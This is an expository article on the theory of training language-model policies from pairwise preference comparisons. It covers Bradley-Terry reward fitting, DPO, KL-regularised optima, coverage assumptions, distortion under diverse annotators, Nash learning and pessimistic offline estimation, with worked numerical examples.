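# What theory guarantees, and does not yet guarantee, about policies trained from preference comparisons

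## How a policy is trained from comparisons and what a guarantee says

Preference training adjusts an AI system using comparisons between responses. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots. A person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm then changes the model being trained so that it gives responses like the winners more often. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. Comparisons are useful because most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, even if they couldn't write an excellent answer themselves or state a rule that picks one out.

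Developers usually judge a trained model by testing it, but tests cover only the prompts that someone thought to try. Learning theorists have therefore looked for proofs that a model trained on a given number and kind of comparisons comes within a stated distance of the best model available. Such proofs exist, but all of them are conditional, and most of the effort in determining whether a guarantee applies to a particular model goes into checking the conditions.

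In this literature, a language model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x. Training starts from a *reference policy*, π_ref, which is the model before any training on comparisons.

### Where preference training sits in current practice

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows pretraining on web text into three parts. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from comparisons. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it learns from the results of a program that checks each answer, for example by running the code the model wrote. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million examples to imitate, about a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. Since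 then, reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of the computing power, and most of the new ideas concern checkable rewards. Comparisons are still used, however. The last stage of the published recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mixes checkable rewards with reward models fitted to preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, explain that comparisons remain in use because a program can verify a calculation but cannot score tone, helpfulness or safety in general.

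The bigger change is that most of the popular datasets for direct preference optimisation, a method described below, now contain comparisons made by AI. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of an AI comparison at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This trade-off is awkward for a theory of guarantees because a larger dataset averages out noise but not bias.

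### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A comparison dataset is a list of entries, each with a prompt x, the response that won, y_w, and the response that lost, y_l. To get from such a list to a better policy one needs some assumption about how the judgments come about. Most of the theory starts from the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and sets

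P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards make the comparison a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

So the worse response wins fairly often, and in this model such an upset is part of how judgments arise, not an error. The model also constrains how win rates relate to each other. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time, which may well not hold in real data.

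The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can identify only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out. Relative rewards are enough for choosing among responses to one prompt, but keeping a quantity such as expected harm below a fixed limit requires knowing its absolute level.

The usual way to recover the rewards is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward function under which the recorded outcomes were most probable. The fitted reward r̂ maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). In practice r̂ is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Theorists often study a simpler version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the response, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). Fitting it is then ordinary logistic regression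 on the differences between the two responses' features. There can still be many features. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model.

In a small example that later sections return to, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and their true rewards are 1 and 0. A therefore wins 73% of comparisons, although the reference policy seldom produces it. If A wins 73 of 100 recorded comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward gap is log(73/27), which is 0.99.

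### The optimum that training aims at

With a reward in hand, the obvious plan is to look for the policy with the highest expected reward. In the example that policy always gives A. The trouble is that developers have r̂ and do not have r, and r̂ is trustworthy only for the kinds of response that the dataset contains. Optimisation tends to move a policy toward responses whose reward r̂ overstates, including responses that hardly occur in the data. Most methods therefore add a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and maximise

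J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and π's responses to them. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The *KL coefficient* β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, let Z(x) be the sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and define

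π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A few lines of algebra, which Lambert writes out in full, turn the objective for that prompt into

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π*, the *KL-regularised optimum*. Under this policy, each response's probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

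In the example with β = 0.5, A gets weight 0.2 · e² = 1.48 and B keeps weight 0.8, so the optimal policy gives A with probability 1.48/2.28, or 0.65. With β = 1, the weight of A is only 0.54 and its probability is 0.40. The policy then gives the worse response 60% of the time even though it is optimal, because moving further from the reference policy would increase the penalty more than the expected reward. The optimal policy therefore depends on β, which the developer chooses.

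*Two-stage RLHF* follows this plan literally. Developers first fit r̂ to the comparisons, then adjust the policy to maximise J with r̂ in place of r. They usually make the adjustment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the current policy generates responses, r̂ scores them, and a small update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes a lot of compute because the policy has to keep generating new responses throughout training.

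### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, *DPO*, that does without the separate reward model. The derivation runs the formula for π* backwards.

1. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Subtract the reward of B from the reward of A. Both contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels: r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)).
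3. Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that A beats B is now a function of π* and π_ref, with no reward in it.
4. Replace the unknown π* by the policy π in training, and apply maximum likelihood to π directly. The loss to minimise is the average over the dataset of −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The quantity inside σ in the last step is the DPO margin, which should equal the reward gap at the optimum. In the example, with β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.649 and 0.351, against reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The logarithms of the two ratios are 1.18 and −0.82. Their difference is 2.00, and multiplying it by β gives 1.00, the reward gap. DPO doesn't fit a separate reward, but the policy it trains determines one up to a constant for each prompt.

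Two-stage RLHF and DPO agree in this example whatever the data. If A wins only 66 of 100 comparisons, a slightly unlucky sample, the two-stage method fits a gap of log(66/34) = 0.66 and computes the optimal policy for that gap, which gives A with probability 0.49. DPO minimises its loss at a margin of 0.66, which gives the same policy. This agreement depends on both the reward model and the policy being free to fit the data exactly. Real networks can't always do so, and the two methods can then produce different policies. Liu and colleagues think an explicit reward model can have the advantage when comparisons are scarce or the modelling assumptions are somewhat wrong, and find DPO most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to capture the preferences. DPO can also miss the optimum, as a later section explains.

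### The form of a guarantee

A typical theorem about such a method has the following form. Certain assumptions hold. Someone draws n comparisons and runs the method. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε,

where ε shrinks as n grows. The left-hand side is the *suboptimality* of π̂. Read in the other direction, the same theorem gives a *sample complexity*: the number of comparisons that brings the suboptimality down to a given ε.

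The guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ because comparisons are random and can mislead. If the example's dataset has only five comparisons, A wins all of them about 21% of the time. Maximum likelihood then has no finite estimate of the reward gap, because a larger gap always fits better. As the fitted gap grows, the resulting policy approaches one that always gives A. With β = 0.5, that limiting policy scores 0.20 on J, while the optimum scores 0.41.

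The untrained reference policy also scores 0.20 on J, so by this objective a policy that always gives the better response is no improvement on no training. The policy from the 66-win sample falls 0.028 short of the optimum on J. Under plain expected reward, the policy that always gives the better response is optimal, and π* falls 0.35 short. A claim that a policy has suboptimality 0.05 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the objective, and papers differ in which one they use.

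Suboptimality is also defined in terms of the true reward r, which nobody observes. A guarantee about suboptimality therefore differs from the accuracy of r̂ on held-out comparisons, which is the easiest figure to report. A reward model can predict those comparisons well and still be a poor target for optimisation, because the optimised policy gives responses that differ from those in the dataset.

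### What has to be true

Five assumptions recur, in one version or another.

The theorem assumes that the preference model is correct. If people's preferences are cyclic, or if two groups of annotators want opposite things, no single r generates the labels and the theorem does not apply. Even where Bradley-Terry fits perfectly, r describes only the preferences behind the labels. When an AI judge supplies the labels, a small ε means that the policy comes close to satisfying the judge's preferences. The next section discusses whether comparisons identify the policy that the developers want.

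*Realisability* means that the true reward, or for DPO the optimal policy, lies in the class of functions that the method can fit. Suppose the reward model in the example could respond only to length, and A and B were equally long. It would assign them the same reward however many comparisons it was trained on. More data reduces random error, but not the error that comes from using a class that excludes the right function. People tend to defend realisability for large networks by citing the networks' flexibility. This is a reasonable hunch, but nobody can verify that realisability holds for a particular reward.

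*Coverage* describes how well the responses in the dataset represent those a policy gives. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, measure it with the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), averaged over the responses that π gives, where μ is the distribution from which the dataset's responses came. The data have *single-policy coverage* if this average stays below a constant C for the optimal policy, and *all-policy coverage* if it does so for every candidate policy. In the example, with responses drawn from the reference policy and β = 0.5, the average is 2.3 for the optimal policy and 5 for the worst candidate, which always gives A.

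Both numbers are small, as expected with only two responses. With real text the difference is enormous. Suppose a response has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and μ gives each token a probability of one half. The whole response then has probability 2^(−100), and a policy that always produces it pushes C above 10^30. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that DPO and similar methods, which work from a fixed dataset, need all-policy coverage to guarantee reaching the optimum, while methods that generate new responses during training need only single-policy coverage. The phrase "under standard coverage assumptions" in an abstract could refer to either kind, so it is worth checking which one the paper means.

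Labels are clean if each is drawn independently from the preference model and recorded correctly. They can be clean even if B beats A 27% of the time. An annotator who misreads the instructions and clicks on the loser, or who submits false comparisons on purpose, produces labels that are not clean.

Finally, the theorems usually describe the exact maximiser of a likelihood or of J, and training may not find it. Developers sometimes stop short of it on purpose. Lambert notes that reward models are commonly trained with just one pass over the comparison data to avoid overfitting, so the resulting r̂ need not be the maximum-likelihood estimate in the theorem. For DPO, the tie to the reference policy holds at the solution of the optimisation problem, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that it does not constrain the policy during training. A run that stops anywhere else has no proven relation to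 π*.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and rates

The inequality above is an *upper bound*, which limits how far one method can end up from the optimum on any problem that meets the assumptions. A *lower bound* applies to all methods. It states that for any method, some problem that meets the assumptions leaves it at least a certain distance from the optimum after n comparisons. To guarantee a given distance from the optimum on every such problem, the number of comparisons in the upper bound is enough, and no method can use fewer than the number in the lower bound.

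The *minimax rate* is the speed at which suboptimality on the worst problem shrinks as n grows, for the method that keeps this worst case smallest. If a method's upper bound shrinks at the same speed as the lower bound, the rate is settled, and without new assumptions another algorithm can improve on the method's guarantee only by a constant factor.

Halving suboptimality takes four times as many comparisons if it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so that sample complexity grows as 1/ε², but only twice as many if it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The example suggests how the faster 1/n rate can arise. In the 66-win sample, the fitted gap was off by 0.34, which made the policy suboptimal by 0.028 on J. Halving that error would reduce the suboptimality to 0.007, a quarter as much. Errors in the gap typically shrink like 1/√n, so suboptimality that grows with their square shrinks like 1/n. This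 argument does not apply when the objective is plain expected reward.

All such results describe the worst case, so a real problem may be much easier than a lower bound suggests. Most papers also state rates only up to constant factors, which can be large. A developer can use such a theorem to see how the amount of data needed grows with the desired accuracy, but can seldom use it to determine whether 50,000 comparisons are enough.

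## Checking that comparisons can identify the wanted policy

Collecting more comparisons reduces random error, but even an unlimited number may not determine which policy a developer wants. Suppose two developers want different policies, but their preferences would produce exactly the same comparison data. No algorithm that uses only this data can give both of them the policy they want. Statisticians would say that the wanted policy is not *identified*, and there is little point in calculating a sample size before ruling this out.

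### What unlimited comparisons reveal

With unlimited data, a developer learns how often one response beats the other in each pair the dataset includes. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from these probabilities without assuming that a hidden reward exists. Bradley-Terry training finds a reward that reproduces the probabilities if there is one. Otherwise, it finds the reward whose predictions come closest on average, with more weight on pairs that occur often in the data. In that case, the fitted reward depends partly on which pairs someone chose to compare.

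Even in the good case, the data leave a constant b(x) undetermined for each prompt x, because comparisons depend only on relative rewards. This constant does not change the KL-regularised optimum π*. Adding b(x) to the rewards multiplies the weight of every response to x by exp(b(x)/β), and multiplies the sum of those weights, Z(x), by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the formula for π*. It also raises the objective J by the average of b(x) for every policy, so the ranking of policies and the suboptimality of each one stay the same.

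However, all responses to a prompt must share the same constant. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, summarises classical results on the Bradley-Terry model, which require chains of comparisons that link every response to every other. Suppose annotators compare short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, but never a short answer with a long one. Each group then has its own free constant. With β = 0.5, raising the reward of all long answers by 1 multiplies their weight in the optimal policy by e², or about 7.4, and the comparisons provide no evidence against this change.

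### The impossibility theorem for ordinal data

*Ordinal* feedback gives only an order, such as "A is better than B", while *cardinal* feedback also gives the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only ordinal data can always select the most preferred model from a set of feasible ones. In their setting, each label records without noise which response the developer prefers, and the result holds for any number of labels.

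The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better response to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers Model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers Model 2. They agree on which response is better for each prompt, so they produce identical labels. The algorithm must therefore return the same model to both, and one developer gets the wrong model. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with a model that corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and a rival that improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. Ordinal labels favour the rival by two wins to one.

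The argument assumes that no feasible policy is best on every prompt. If the developer could have the best response to every prompt at once, knowing only how the responses rank would be enough to maximise expected reward. Training seldom allows that. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them had risen since the start, while the overall loss fell. A KL penalty also forces a trade-off within a single prompt. In the running example of responses A and B, labels that always favour A are consistent with a reward gap of either 1 or 2, but with β = 0.5 the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.65 if the gap is 1 and 0.93 if it is 2.

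Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, estimate how much utility can be lost this way. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed set S of strategies for answering, and training as learning which strategy to use on which prompt. In their setup, the model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every prompt. They show that any algorithm can end up with an average utility smaller than the best attainable by a factor of order √|S|, even if annotators all agree and there are noiseless labels for every pair of strategies on every prompt.

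Comparisons are especially likely to undervalue a strategy that does reasonably well everywhere, because it can lose most individual comparisons and still be the best overall. The paper suggests that backtracking, in which a model goes back over its own steps, is such a strategy. In a test on 50 questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro played the annotator and compared two correct answers to each question, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Because the test used only correct answers, it measures how backtracking is judged when it wasn't needed, and leaves out cases where it would have corrected a wrong answer.

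### Whether noise reveals the strength of a preference

The impossibility theorem assumes labels that never vary, but real annotators are inconsistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their inconsistency is informative because each win rate corresponds to one size of reward gap. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine every reward gap on the same scale for all prompts, which is enough to identify the KL-regularised optimum.

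The disagreement is therefore about noise. The reply requires the win probability to be a known function of the utility gap, and the same function for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is hard to verify, and they give an alternative that looks just as natural, in which A beats B with probability u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)), where u is utility. This is still a Bradley-Terry model, with r = log u, so comparisons generated this way would pass any test of Bradley-Terry. But the fitted reward is now the logarithm of what the developer wants to maximise. If two responses have utilities 0.9 and 0.3 on one prompt, and 0.09 and 0.03 on another, the better one wins 75% of the time on both prompts and the fitted gap is 1.10 on both, although choosing the better response raises utility ten times as much on the first. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss can grow in proportion to |S| under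 this kind of noise.

Whitfill and Slocum give more practical reasons to doubt that frequency measures importance. People almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry would assign both improvements about the same reward gap. They add that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair of responses, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. This second objection seems weaker to the extent that realisability holds, since a reward model pools evidence from many similar pairs.

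They also asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of the rewards implied by DPO. This probably overstates how badly Bradley-Terry does, since a model trained on the same kind of number it has to predict should have some advantage. Still, the difference should have been small if choice frequencies already captured what people would pay.

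A developer who uses Bradley-Terry to weigh one prompt against another is thus assuming that annotators' hesitation measures importance. The impossibility theorem applies in full only if hesitation carries no information about importance. Neither assumption seems right for real annotators, who waver more over close calls but can spot a typo as reliably as a dangerous dose.

### Why the learned ranking follows win rates

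Even if Bradley-Terry describes each person exactly, the identification problem comes back as soon as people differ. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for each response. A person prefers response C to response D with probability σ(s(u(C) − u(D))), where s is the *sharpness* of preferences. When s is large, people nearly always choose the response they like better, even if the difference is small.

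Suppose a chatbot can answer a request for a cake recipe with a nut-free version or a standard one. A fifth of its users are allergic to nuts, and they get a utility of 1 from the nut-free recipe and 0 from the standard one. The other 80% get 0 from the nut-free recipe and 0.12 from the standard one. With s = 5, allergic users choose the nut-free recipe 99.3% of the time and the others choose it 35.4% of the time, so its overall win rate is 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.354 = 0.482. The standard recipe wins the other 51.8% of comparisons and gets the higher fitted reward, although its average utility is 0.096, against 0.20 for the nut-free one. This happens because an allergic user's choice counts as only one win per comparison, however much more utility the nut-free recipe gives them.

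A better algorithm would not help if each user supplies only one comparison. If all users were alike and valued the standard recipe 0.014 more than the nut-free one, the standard recipe would also win 51.8% of the time, but in that case it would be the better choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connections with voting theory, explains that comparisons reveal the average of σ over the population. Since σ is curved, that average doesn't determine the average utility gap.

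With more than two responses, the fitted ranking follows the *Borda score*, the probability that a response beats an opponent drawn at random from the distribution used for comparisons. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case where each response can have any reward. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

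Borda(y) = average over opponents z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda score has the higher reward. The response with the highest score is the *Borda winner*, and without a KL penalty RLHF puts all its probability on it. A response's score also depends on the responses it is compared with. If a language model generates twenty paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another, beating the first answer counts twenty times as much as beating the second, and the rewards of unrelated responses can change too.

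### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion* is the largest value, over all populations, of the best attainable average utility divided by the learned policy's average utility, given unlimited comparisons. In the recipe example, the ratio is 0.20/0.096, or about 2.08. Gölz and colleagues compare policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, and show that their upper bounds also hold for training with a KL penalty.

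They prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is close to s/2 once s is large and equals 2.53 at s = 5. The proof extends the recipe example to many responses, and adjusts the size of the minority until every pair splits evenly. The data then look like coin tosses and contain no trace of the response that the minority needs.

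One method attains this bound exactly. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other allowed policy.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about s/2 | at least about s/2 |
| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about s and a multiple of s² | can grow exponentially in s; unbounded if pairs are correlated |

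The proof for Nash learning is short. The learned policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, since that is one of the allowed opponents. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the logistic curve satisfies

σ(s(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ s(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.

Averaging over people and responses turns the left-hand side into the Nash policy's win rate minus one half, which is at least zero. On the right, u becomes the average utility of the Nash policy and v becomes that of the best policy. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which is the bound above.

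An example with three responses, again with s = 5, shows how RLHF can do so much worse. For 97% of people, E has utility 1, C has 0.2 and D has 0. For the other 3%, D has utility 1 and the others have 0. C beats D in 71% of direct comparisons, and its average utility is 0.194, compared with 0.03 for D. But D beats E 3.6% of the time, while C beats E only 3.2% of the time. If E appears in the data 150 times as often as either of the others, D therefore has a higher Borda score than C, and so a higher reward. This does no harm as long as the policy can give E, the best response. But if the reference policy almost never produces E, the KL limit leaves a choice between C and D, and RLHF selects D. The average utility is then about 6.5 times lower than with C. At s = 10, the same construction with a much smaller minority gives a ratio of around 600.

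The construction relies on comparisons between responses drawn from a very different distribution than the reference policy's. When the two distributions are the same, the worst case Gölz and colleagues know of is about s, but they leave open how bad RLHF can be. The unbounded result requires correlated pairs, where the choice of one response affects which responses it is compared with. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry to users' votes, oversamples new and highly ranked models, so it may have this problem.

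The value of s in practice is an empirical question. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might, 1% of the time, choose the worst possible response over the best, which gives s = 4.6. The bound for Nash learning is then 2.34, so its policy achieves at least 43% of the best attainable average utility. In the worst case, this shortfall remains even with unlimited data.

### Nash learning and cyclic preferences

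Researchers originally proposed Nash learning for preferences that no reward can represent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Each annotator is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley-Terry gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites evidence of cyclic preferences in human data.

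Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and its payoff is the probability that annotators prefer its response to the other's. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither policy's payoff can be raised by changing that policy alone. In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. If one response wins a majority against every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, so Nash learning also picks the standard recipe in the recipe example.

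In practice both players also pay a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. The equilibrium is then unique, and its policy satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π)/β),

where P(y beats π) is the win rate of y against the policy's own responses. This is the formula for π* with a win rate in place of the reward. The two targets differ even when Bradley-Terry is correct. In the running example with β = 0.5, A's win rate is always 0.23 above B's, and the equilibrium gives A with probability 0.28, compared with 0.65 for the KL-regularised optimum. A guarantee for Nash learning therefore says nothing directly about suboptimality on J. Theorists measure it instead by the *duality gap*, the total that the two players could still gain by switching to their best responses.

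When preferences form a cycle, a policy that keeps moving toward whatever beats its current responses can go from A to C to B and back to A without reaching the equilibrium. For several algorithms, only the average of all the policies visited during training provably converges, and storing every past version of a large language model is impractical. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, avoid the need for this average. Their algorithm takes a trial step, computes win rates against the policy it reaches, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates for the real step. They prove that the final policy approaches the regularised equilibrium, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor at each update. Noise in the estimated win rates adds an error proportional to its variance. The proof gives every response its own adjustable parameter,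 whereas in a neural network responses share parameters.

Those results assume that win rates are available during training. For a fixed dataset of n comparisons, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, estimate the win probabilities by least squares and solve the resulting game. They prove that the duality gap is at most of order

(1/β + 1/β³) · C/n,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Earlier work had reached only 1/√n, using deliberately pessimistic estimates for responses that are rare in the data. The dependence on β is steep: the factor in brackets is 10 at β = 0.5 and 1,010 at β = 0.1.

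The constant C measures *unilateral coverage*, which requires the data to represent every pairing of the equilibrium policy with any policy. This is a stronger requirement than single-policy coverage, and Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that it is necessary for games of this kind. They also assume realisability, which here means that the class of functions being fitted contains the true win probabilities. Nash learning thus doesn't assume that a reward exists, but it needs data with broader coverage.

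There is less direct evidence that the method helps. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, reports that one version won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF-trained version of the same model on text summarisation. It gives the method's drawback as having to solve a two-sided optimisation problem. Nash learning optimises win rate, so this result doesn't show that average utility improved. The equilibrium also isn't the only candidate target for cyclic preferences. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) builds another from a weighted graph of pairwise preferences.

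### Collecting a little more information

The lower bound on distortion assumes that each person gives one comparison and that everyone gets the same policy. Relaxing either assumption can help. Many comparisons from the same person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how preferences are distributed across the population, under some conditions on the structure of those preferences. The time an annotator takes to decide may also indicate how strong the preference is.

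*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to policies that depend on group membership, such as a chatbot whose user accounts record nut allergies. Its algorithm uses one comparison per user and approaches the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below what the worst-case theory permits. However, the developer must name the groups in advance, and small groups need more data.

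The other remedy is to ask directly how much better one response is than another. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant using on the order of log²|S| of these cardinal questions. With ordinal data alone, distortion can reach order √|S| even without noise. Their analogy treats prompts as voters, so the number of questions is best read as a number per prompt. With 1,000 strategies, log²|S| is about 48, compared with nearly 500,000 possible pairs. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so 48 isn't a recommended number of questions, but the result suggests that a small share of cardinal labels could greatly reduce distortion. Those labels have to measure true utility, and Zhao and colleagues regard how to design such questions as an open problem.

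One attempt, by Whitfill and Slocum, uses willingness to pay. They fit reward gaps to the amounts labelers state, and prove that with enough data this selects the most preferred feasible model if a dollar is always worth the same to a given person. Their labelers reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. One test used models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole. A version of DPO trained on the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. After full training on the real data, the two versions gave the preferred response about equally often. The version trained on amounts did better when cases were weighted by the stated amounts (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse on questions of style.

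Nobody in this study paid, and people may state amounts they would not spend. Comparing amounts between people is even harder. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. This corrects for some people naming larger sums than others, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care. That suits their purpose of recovering a single developer's priorities across prompts, but it would not determine how much weight the allergic users should get.

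## Estimating how many comparisons a fixed dataset must hold

Suppose the comparisons identify the wanted policy because one hidden reward generates every label through the Bradley-Terry model and all labels are clean. The trained policy still differs from the optimal one because of random error. The developer collects all the comparisons before training and cannot ask for more, which theorists call the *offline* setting.

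### Where maximum likelihood falls short

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the linear reward w·φ(x, y) with d known features. They measure suboptimality on plain expected reward, without a KL penalty. Their first result concerns the weights that maximum likelihood finds. With probability 1 − δ, the squared error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, is at most of order

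(d + log(1/δ))/n,

times a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which the next section discusses.

This bound applies to pairs like those in the dataset. A *greedy* policy, which always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, may choose a response that the dataset hardly covers. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with only four responses. In a concrete version of their example, a joke lowers an answer's reward by 1 and a cited source raises it by 0.1. The four rewards are then 0 for a plain answer, 0.1 with only a source, −1 with only a joke and −0.9 with both.

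All but one of the n comparisons compare the answer that has both a source and a joke with the joke-only answer, so they measure how much a source adds to the reward. The last one compares the joke-only answer with the plain one, and the joke-only answer wins 27% of the time. When it wins, maximum likelihood usually gives jokes a positive weight. The greedy policy then chooses an answer with a joke, whose reward is at least 1 lower than that of the source-only answer. Expected suboptimality stays above 0.1 however large n is, because every additional comparison is about sources.

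The dataset still contains enough information to choose well. No comparison includes the source-only answer, but its advantage over the plain answer is the value of a source, which the data measure n − 1 times.

### Pessimism step by step

The remedy is *pessimism*, which means judging each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues implement it in four steps.

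1. Fit the weights ŵ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set of all weights whose predicted gaps differ little from those of ŵ on the dataset's pairs. Its radius f is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), and it contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ.
3. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set would give it.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

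For a linear reward, the third step has an exact formula. Let u be the policy's average feature vector minus that of a baseline response, which is needed because comparisons reveal only relative rewards. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the dataset, where z is the difference between the two responses' features in a pair. The pessimistic value is then

ŵ·u − f · √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The square root, written Λ below, is small if the features that distinguish the policy from the baseline vary often in the dataset. In practice, adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ ensures that the inverse exists.

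With the plain answer as the baseline, the penalty for the source-only answer in the example is about f, which shrinks like 1/√n. For an answer with a joke, the penalty is about √n · f, which doesn't shrink because the dataset has only one comparison about jokes, however large n is. This penalty outweighs whatever that comparison added to the fitted reward. If n is too small to tell whether a source is worth anything, the algorithm gives the plain answer and loses only 0.1.

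The general proof that this works assumes that the true weights lie in the confidence set, so no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The chosen policy's pessimistic value is at least as high as the optimal policy's. Its true value is therefore also at least as high as the optimal policy's pessimistic value, so its suboptimality is at most 2fΛ, with Λ computed for the optimal policy. Poor coverage of other policies does not loosen this bound.

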